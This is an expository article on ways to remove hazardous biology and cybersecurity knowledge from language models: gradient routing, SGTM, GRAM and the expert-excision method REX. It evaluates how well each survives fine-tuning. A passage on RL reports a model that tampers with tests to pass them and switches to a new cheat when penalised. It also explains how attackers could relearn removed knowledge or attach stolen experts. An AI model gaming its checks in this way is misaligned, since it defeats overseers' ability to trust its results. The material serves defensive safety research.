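If a developer can label every virology document, filtering removes the subject at least as well as routing does. Routing has an advantage when some labels are missing, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Labelled examples first build features in the removable part. These features also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

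In the tiny network, suppose m2 has reached 0.9 when an unlabelled virology example arrives. No mask applies, so both weights can change, but the remaining error is only 0.1, so each rises by 0.05. Without the module, c2 would have risen by 0.5.

If a share q of the virology examples has no label, and the steps are small, the core ends up with this share of the skill:

core's share = q / (1 + q)

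When half of the labels are missing, the core holds a third of the skill. Filtering would remove only the labelled half of the data, so the core would train on the unlabelled half as ordinary text and eventually learn the whole skill.

Cloud and colleagues found this advantage in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the total. Whenever some of these forest stories were unlabeled, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, and it still did so after the model was fine-tuned on 64 of them. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering withstood the fine-tuning best. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when more text was routed.

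Absorption can extend to related subjects. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Absorption works only if the removable part is active on unlabelled text. DEMix, an older design, gives each kind of text its own expert and runs only that expert. In the story test, DEMix ran only its ordinary expert on unlabelled tree stories, so that expert learned them. Deleting the tree-story expert therefore didn't remove what the model had learned about tree stories unless every tree story had been labelled.

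### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which combines routing with training the rest of the network on its own. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP neurons for the target subject. They divided the training examples into three groups.

| Training text | Removable part during prediction | Weights that can change |
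|---|---|---|
| labelled as the target subject | on | removable part only |
| labelled as something else | off | all the others |
| unlabelled | on | all |

SGTM computes the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In their experiments, Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked gradients as they passed back through selected layers. That also changed the gradients reaching earlier layers, so training on the target text updated some weights meant for other subjects.

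The model can stay coherent after deletion because of the training described in the second row of the table. On text labelled as something else, the removable part is set to zero, as it will be after deletion, so the rest of the network can't come to rely on it for this text. Layer dropout prepares a network for deletion in a similar way, but SGTM always switches off the same part. SGTM needs only a sample of reliably labelled harmless text, which was a quarter of the ordinary text in one experiment and a tenth in another.

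In the first experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate the errors of a real classifier. Filtering did slightly better with perfect labels, but SGTM removed more Spanish when any labels were missing. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much as a perfect filter. The SGTM model also lost some English, ending up about as good at it as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training.

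To measure how much Spanish escaped into the rest of the network, they calculated

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens seen

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. A filtered model has 100% leakage by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

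The gradients partly support the absorption explanation. When Shilov and colleagues ran Spanish stories through the trained model without any masks, the gradients were much larger, relative to the weights, in the removable part than elsewhere. English stories showed the opposite pattern. But the weights outside the removable part received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

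### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment is more realistic because the labels came from Wikipedia's own automatic classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, 3.7% of them from biology articles. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

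The table expresses each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 30% means that an ordinary model would have needed 30% less computation to reach the same loss. The last column shows how many biology tokens it took to bring each model back to the ordinary model's biology loss. That column includes RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects | Biology tokens to relearn |
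|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| RMU | not reported | not reported | not reported | 13 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they trained for just as long, with other articles in place of the filtered ones. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but its penalty on general subjects was about 6% of the training computation. Its advantage over filtering in removing biology is small, since all three models ended with a biology loss that an ordinary model reaches with at most 5% of its training.

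Relearning biology took much more text after SGTM than after RMU, an unlearning method. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. Relearning the subject took about two thirds of that amount after SGTM and about a tenth after RMU. SGTM also resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did, although the SGTM model had trained on all the biology articles.

Part of this resistance could have come from SGTM's slightly weaker general performance. Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their loss on general subjects matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

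Even before the deletion, the model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because only a few neurons and one head per layer could learn from labelled biology text. Shilov and colleagues reduced this penalty to 30% by enlarging the removable part and letting biology text also update the embeddings and the MLPs' output matrices. But the penalty on biology after deletion then fell from 99% to 88%, so a developer who wants a model that is useful both with and without the removable part may have to accept weaker removal.

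### GRAM

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, introduced a method for getting many such versions from one training run. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) add a small MLP for each sensitive subject next to the main MLP in every layer:

output = core(h) + m_1 · module_1(h) + m_2 · module_2(h) + …

Here h is the vector that enters the MLPs, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The label determines the module during training and the operator chooses it afterwards, so there is no router. EMO instead groups experts without labels, so a developer can't decide in advance which group will hold a subject.

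Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a batch of text on a sensitive subject also updates the core. The subject's own module is always on and always learns.
- Core robustness is the probability that a batch of general text runs with one randomly chosen module switched on, in which case both the core and that module learn.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on each sensitive subject.

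In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues set auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2. Every virology batch updates the virology module, and about half also update the core. GRAM therefore deliberately lets the core learn some virology, which SGTM is designed to avoid. About 80% of general-text batches run with every module off.

### Measuring what is left

An increase in loss is hard to compare between subjects and model sizes, so Roland and colleagues convert it into a compute ratio:

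compute ratio = training steps at which an ordinary model reaches this loss / steps in its full training

The ordinary model has seen all the data. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology after s steps is 10 · s^(−0.1). Its loss is 4.27 after 5,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. If a GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 4.27, its compute ratio is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5.

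In this example, a ratio of 0.5 means that perplexity is 71 instead of 54, not that half of the knowledge is gone. Even a model that has never seen virology has a ratio well above zero, because it learns grammar and some biology from general text. The useful comparison is therefore with a filtered model.

To check whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden, Roland and colleagues use an elicitation test, in which they fine-tune the model on a small sample of the removed subject and record the best result.

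The researchers first tested GRAM on 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, with modules for four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. For the elicitation test, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short text sequences per removed topic. The table compares GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt, and two methods that start with a core trained only on general text. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible. Of the two methods that start with a core, LoRA freezes it and trains small added matrices for each topic, while the other fine-tunes a full copy.

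| Method | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| a full copy for each topic | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed nearly identically to filtering on all four measures. MaxEnt preserved general performance equally well, but the elicitation test brought back almost everything it had removed. LoRA's lower figures for removed topics don't necessarily show better removal, because its general performance was lower too.

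Text samples suggest that the GRAM model stayed coherent. Roland and colleagues gave it the opening of a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the boy finds a small glowing alien. With all the modules off, he sees "tiny robots working in the fields" and runs out to help them. Another story, which began ten minutes before a fireworks show, lost its urgency but was still about fireworks.

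Varying the core robustness setting shows how much this depends on training with the modules off. With core robustness at 1, some module was always on during training on general text, and deleting all the modules reduced the compute ratio on general text to 0.79. With core robustness at 0, the ratio was 0.98 without modules but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never learned to work on general text. With core robustness between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with or without a module on.

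Auxiliary spread controls how much of a subject gets into the core. Increasing it from 0 to 1 improved the score on general text from 0.90 to 0.97 and on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04. But it also made subjects much harder to remove. The score on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89, and reached 0.97 after elicitation.

### Four dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a difference in loss would reflect a paper's subject and not its layout.

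GRAM and LoRA both performed almost the same as separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed. They also withstood the elicitation test about as well as the filtered models, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. In example sentences, switching off a module mainly raised the loss on specialised terms such as "fission" and left the loss on function words almost unchanged. Scaling a module's output from 0 to 1 smoothly raised performance on its subject, with no visible effect on general text, so an operator can also turn a module down gradually.

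Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, one for each subject and one with none of them. GRAM produced all five in a single run that took as much computation as training one ordinary model. Its four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules, a combination that never occurred in training, and performance on virology stayed the same. When they switched on all four LoRA adapters, performance dropped in every category.

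The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels for 400-million-parameter models and trained GRAM on the unlabelled text with every module on. After they deleted the modules, the compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, which had to treat the unlabelled text as general. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 of the alternatives. The lower ratio on the sensitive subjects is the best reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA. If the labels are complete and users need only one subject at a time, LoRA is a strong alternative, and its core never trains on the sensitive text.

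### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. At every size, GRAM and LoRA stayed close to a model trained only on general text and virology. The compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. A likely reason is that small models gain mostly general language skills from specialised text, while large ones also learn its subject matter, which general text can't replace.

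This trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. In a summary of the work, Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. If a certain level of skill in virology is dangerous, a large model could reach it even with a low compute ratio.

Resistance to elicitation also improved with model size, but the test became easier to pass because the amount of text it used stayed fixed at 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens, for each removed subject. That was about a fifth of the text on each subject for the 50-million-parameter model, 1.3% for the 800-million-parameter one and 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter one. The filtered models faced the same test, so the comparison between methods is fair, but the trend can't show how well a large model would withstand an attacker with much more data. Roland and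 colleagues expect that larger budgets would bring back part of the capability even in filtered models. Shilov and colleagues measured how much text a full recovery would take for SGTM, but Roland and colleagues did not make that measurement for their models.

The evidence is also weaker for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, they also changed how GRAM accumulates gradients, which made GRAM's performance on the kept subject unusually high.

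### Limits of the separation

The label experiments for both SGTM and GRAM hid labels at random. A real classifier would more often miss text that looks unusual, such as dangerous information in an article about something else. Absorption might work less well on such text, because the features in the module may not help to predict it. The Wikipedia experiment had natural errors of this kind, so it is better evidence on this point, but its model was very small.

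Some capabilities don't match a subject that anyone can label. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and filtering or routing only the text about weapons would leave that biology in the core. Removing all of biology would also remove much of what users need. Even SGTM's fairly successful removal of biology caused a 38% compute penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For capabilities so closely connected to useful knowledge, routing might offer a better compromise than filtering, but Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that routing can't avoid the trade-off.

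Routing can target a behaviour instead of a subject if a monitor can recognise some examples of that behaviour. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the test. Their monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When they penalised it, the model learned another, which it used in about 26% of its answers. When they instead routed the flagged answers to an added module and deleted it after training, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model still solved more puzzles than before. When they trained the same module without routing, deleting it left cheating at about 22%. They also used a version of the method on a 32-billion-parameter model. In these experiments, they added the modules to finished models, so the results don't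 show that pretraining with GRAM works at that size.

The experiments on knowledge mostly measured prediction loss. None of them tested whether someone could still get useful help with a dangerous task, and Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for such tests. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Reinforcement learning and instruction tuning change weights throughout the network, so the core could learn to do what a module did. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

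A user could also put the missing knowledge back by pasting virology papers into the prompt. In an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues reply that a company could monitor such prompts and that processing so much material takes far more computation than using knowledge stored in the model. The company can't monitor prompts if the model's weights are public. Deleting the modules before release would still keep the knowledge out of the download, but only if the developer had planned for this before pretraining. REX, a later method, is intended to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts after a model has been trained.

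## Can hazardous knowledge be moved into removable experts after training?

Unlike SGTM and GRAM, REX starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model. Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced it in October 2026 in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. They add a few new experts to every layer, train the model until hazardous text runs mainly through them, and remove them before release. The training uses at most about 270 million tokens for biology and 12 million for cybersecurity, very little compared with pretraining.

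They tested REX on three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They removed biology and cybersecurity separately from each model, which made six settings, and compared the results with those of nine unlearning methods. The hazard tests were WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber, where guessing scores about 25%.

### Moving the knowledge

The first step is to find the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. Suppose it picks expert A for 10% of hazardous tokens and 9% of general ones, and expert B for 6% and 1%. B is the better one to copy because its difference is larger, even though A processes more hazardous text. Jin and colleagues copy the eight experts with the largest difference in each layer, along with the router weights that determine when each one runs. They also scale the eight originals to 30–70% of their strength, because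 at full strength these would compete with their copies for hazardous text. Scaling them to zero would have badly damaged the model's general abilities.

The training that follows masks gradients much as SGTM does, so hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the original ones. The new experts are also masked when the model processes general text. Both kinds of text train the router, while attention and the embeddings stay frozen. Unlike at the start of pretraining, the original experts already have the hazardous knowledge, so the method depends on that knowledge fading while they train only on general text.

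"Moving" knowledge is a loose description of this. In four of the six settings, the new experts had a learning rate of zero, so they remained slightly noisy copies of existing experts. In those settings, hazardous text trained only the router. The only changes were which experts handled that text and whatever the original experts forgot.

In ordinary use nobody labels the text, so the router has to learn to recognise hazardous text by itself. Two penalties during training do most of this work. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 they are

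penalty on hazardous text = 6 · max(0, 0.75 − share)

penalty on general text = 30 · max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here "share" is the part of the gate weight that goes to the new experts, s is the router's score for the eighth-ranked original expert, and h is the router's highest score for a new expert. If the new experts get half the weight on hazardous text, the first penalty is 1.5. If s is 2.0 and h is 1.95 on general text, the second penalty is also 1.5, and it reaches zero once h falls to 1.9. Only the eight highest-scoring experts process each token, so a new expert that scores below the eighth original expert does not run.

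Unlearning can fail in mixture-of-experts models if the router's choices aren't controlled. *SEUF* (2024) found that existing methods tended to shift those choices away from the experts that held the target knowledge. Judging by its loss on the target text, the model then appeared to have forgotten that knowledge, but those experts were largely intact. The unlearning also damaged other experts that the model needed for general tasks. Routing shifted even when the routers were frozen, because changing one layer's output changes the next router's input.

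With REX, the new experts' share of the gate weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Their share reached only 35–47% on cybersecurity text, which had far less training data, and was at most about 20% on general text.

The developer then cuts out the new experts and their router weights, keeps a copy of them, and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model. RMU disrupts the residual stream on hazardous text by minimising

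loss = |x − c · u|² on hazardous text + α · |x − x_before|² on general text

where x is the stream at one early layer, u is a fixed random direction, c is a large constant and α sets how strongly the loss protects general text. The first term pushes the stream towards a meaningless vector whenever the text is hazardous. The second keeps it close to its earlier value otherwise. This cleanup changes only the feed-forward weights of three early layers.

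### What the excision removes by itself

In the paper's most prominent result, cutting the new experts out of Qwen3.5 lowers its WMDP-Bio score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while its MMLU score falls only from 80.1% to 77.2%. But the model with the experts and the model without them had both already been through the cleanup. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy at each step.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
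|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| after the training, new experts attached | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| new experts cut out | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| cut out, then cleaned | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| cleaned, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| original model, cleaned only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |

Excision alone lowers the score by 18.9 points in Qwen3.5, 15.1 in Intern-S2 and 6.0 in Gemma 4, leaving the models with 65% to 84% of their original margin over guessing. The cleanup then lowers the score by another 31 to 37 points. When the cleanup is applied to the original model without excision, the score comes within 4 to 15 points of the full method's. The cleanup therefore accounts for most of the drop.

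Jin and colleagues' conclusion that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge is too strong. They base it on the fifth row, where putting these experts back raises Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 80.8%. But the same model scored 62.9% without them before the cleanup, so much of the knowledge must have been in the remaining weights, nearly all of which the cleanup left unchanged. With the new experts attached, the router sends most hazardous text around the disrupted experts. Putting the new experts back may therefore both add their own knowledge and restore access to knowledge elsewhere in the network.

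Deleting the new experts has a specific effect. In Intern-S2, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, whereas deleting eight random original experts per layer left the score at 78.9% on average over five trials. The MMLU score was about 82% in both cases. The control deletes the same number of experts, but the new experts carry most of the gate weight on hazardous text, while eight random ones out of 256 carry very little. A closer control would delete the experts that the original model used most on hazardous text.

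Removing parts of the training changed the excised Intern-S2's score modestly. It scored 64.3% with the full training, 68.4% with gradient masking alone, 70.2% without the steering penalties, and 65.9% without the masking of new experts on general text.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

MMLU accuracy fell only slightly overall, but it fell sharply in biology. Ten of the test's subjects, which make up 15% of its questions, cover biology and health. On these, excision and cleanup together lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 66.9% in Qwen3.5, from 88.7% to 68.2% in Intern-S2 and from 81.5% to 59.8% in Gemma 4. On all other subjects, the models lost between 1.2 and 2.8 points. Removing cybersecurity had a similar effect on the four computer science subjects, where accuracy fell by between 15 and 23 points.

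Later fine-tuning restored 6 to 9 points in biology and health, but scores in these subjects were still 12 to 15 points below the original. The cleanup alone did much less damage. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on the biology and health questions after cleanup without excision, but 68.2% after both. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that excision removes knowledge while the cleanup only suppresses answers. It also means that excision doesn't separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology very well.

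### Ruined models that look safe

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3.5 the lowest WMDP-Bio score of all the methods. It reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on hazardous text. The loss has no upper limit, so the method can keep making the predictions worse. The table shows the effect on Qwen3.5. Gradient difference, a variant, also trains on general text to protect the model's other abilities.

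| Target subject | Method | Hazard test | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biology | none (original) | 83.2 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| biology | REX | 32.4 | 77.2 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| biology | RMU | 44.1 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.7 |
| biology | gradient ascent | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| cybersecurity | none (original) | 57.6 | 82.4 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| cybersecurity | gradient difference | 36.9 | 78.6 | 84.3 | 0.0 |

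Gradient ascent leaves the model hardly able to do anything, so the hazard test alone would make it look like perfect forgetting. The damage from gradient difference is harder to detect, because MMLU and HellaSwag scores stay nearly normal and only the written mathematics shows serious damage. Jin and colleagues sensibly left a method out of their rankings if it scored less than half the original model's score on any of four general tests.

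After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the Qwen3.5 model ruined by gradient ascent scored 80.5% on MMLU. The fine-tuning data was far too small to teach it that much from scratch, so most of its knowledge must also have survived, in a form it couldn't use. Jin and colleagues give no hazard score for this model after fine-tuning, but that score probably recovered too. Gemma 4, however, stayed near chance after the same treatment.

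Other papers report the same problem. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that gradient ascent brought hazard scores close to guessing but substantially lowered MMLU scores. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the strongest intervention reduced accuracy on WMDP-Cyber to 26.8%, but the model then gave empty answers to 91 of 100 cybersecurity prompts.

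The damage can also reach harmless questions. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) collected prompts that the original model answered well and unlearned models answered badly. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one unlearned model repeated the word "here". The prompts were selected because they caused failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures the share of a model's answers to questions about the removed material that are gibberish.

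王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, describes work by a group at Hefei University of Technology on models that accept images. After unlearning with an existing method, one model repeated a single word when asked where a person lived, and gave the same word when asked about the hair colour of someone in a photo. Shi Zenglin, who leads the group, points out that such a model could get an excellent forgetting score if the test only counted how much private information it revealed. The group therefore scores the coherence of answers separately.

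By these standards the REX models are coherent. In five of the six settings, they solve nearly as many GSM8K problems as the originals. In the sixth, Gemma 4 with cybersecurity removed, the GSM8K score fell from 71.4% to 53.6% but recovered to 69.9% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned REX models also follow instructions about as well as the originals. Jin and colleagues did not test long reasoning, which is often the first ability to fail in pruned models.

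### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

People routinely fine-tune models with public weights, so Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science content. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after this fine-tuning.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
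| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, cut before fine-tuning | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, cut after fine-tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. For these results, they put the hazardous experts back, fine-tuned the whole model and then cut the experts out again. Intern-S2 still rebounded to 55.0%, a margin over guessing half as large as the fine-tuned original's.

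Only someone who has the withheld experts can work in this order. Anyone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them, so the third row is a better guide to what happens after release. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in that row are almost identical to those after excision but before any cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the excision. In Gemma 4, part of the cleanup's effect remained.

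Jin and colleagues attribute the lower scores in the last row to the router, which sends related text to the hazardous experts while they are attached, so removing those experts also removes most of what the model learned from that text. This resembles absorption in gradient routing. The routing may also protect the cleanup, because training on text that bypasses the disrupted experts does little to repair them. If so, fine-tuning the public model later could repair them and raise its score well above 42.8%. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the public model a second time, so this is untested.

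Much less cybersecurity knowledge came back. The three models scored 27.3%, 29.8% and 34.0% on WMDP-Cyber when the experts were removed after fine-tuning, and all scored about 36% when the experts were removed first. The original models had scored only 51% to 59%, so there was less to remove. For Gemma 4, one of the nine unlearning methods did almost as well as REX, with 35.5%.

### Where the remaining risk lies

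The paper doesn't include an elicitation test with hazardous data. The fine-tuning shows how well the removal survives ordinary use, but an attacker would train the model on the biology that the developer had removed. Roland and colleagues ran this kind of test on GRAM, with a small amount of text.

Results for other methods give little reason to expect the cleanup to hold. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) fine-tuned several well-known unlearned models on WMDP-Bio data and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker tried enough learning rates. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often report that their defences resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Shone and Dunlap's finding that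 most unlearning methods hide knowledge also fits what happened to the cleanup in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2.

The excision might hold up better, but showing this would require a demanding test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, reports that its models resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. That is slightly more text than Jin and colleagues used, and all of it was chosen to restore the missing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also argues that good data for this attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. An attacker who starts from a model that already scores 63% may need much less data.

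A different risk is that someone could steal the withheld experts. With them attached, the fine-tuned models score within 6 points of the fine-tuned originals on both hazard tests, so a thief would get nearly the full capability, as a vetted laboratory does. The public and full versions share all their other weights, so the thief could attach the stolen experts and their router weights to the public model without any training. The withheld experts make up only about 3% of the experts in Qwen3.5, which makes them easier to copy than a whole model.

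A developer can guard this file, or destroy it and give up the version for vetted users. The developer can do neither with any knowledge that remains in the public model, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. On present evidence, the public model is therefore the greater concern, at least for biology, where 30% to 50% of the margin over guessing remains even in the best case. REX offers no practical protection for the three models in these experiments, because their original weights are already public. A developer would have to apply REX before the first release and never publish the original weights.
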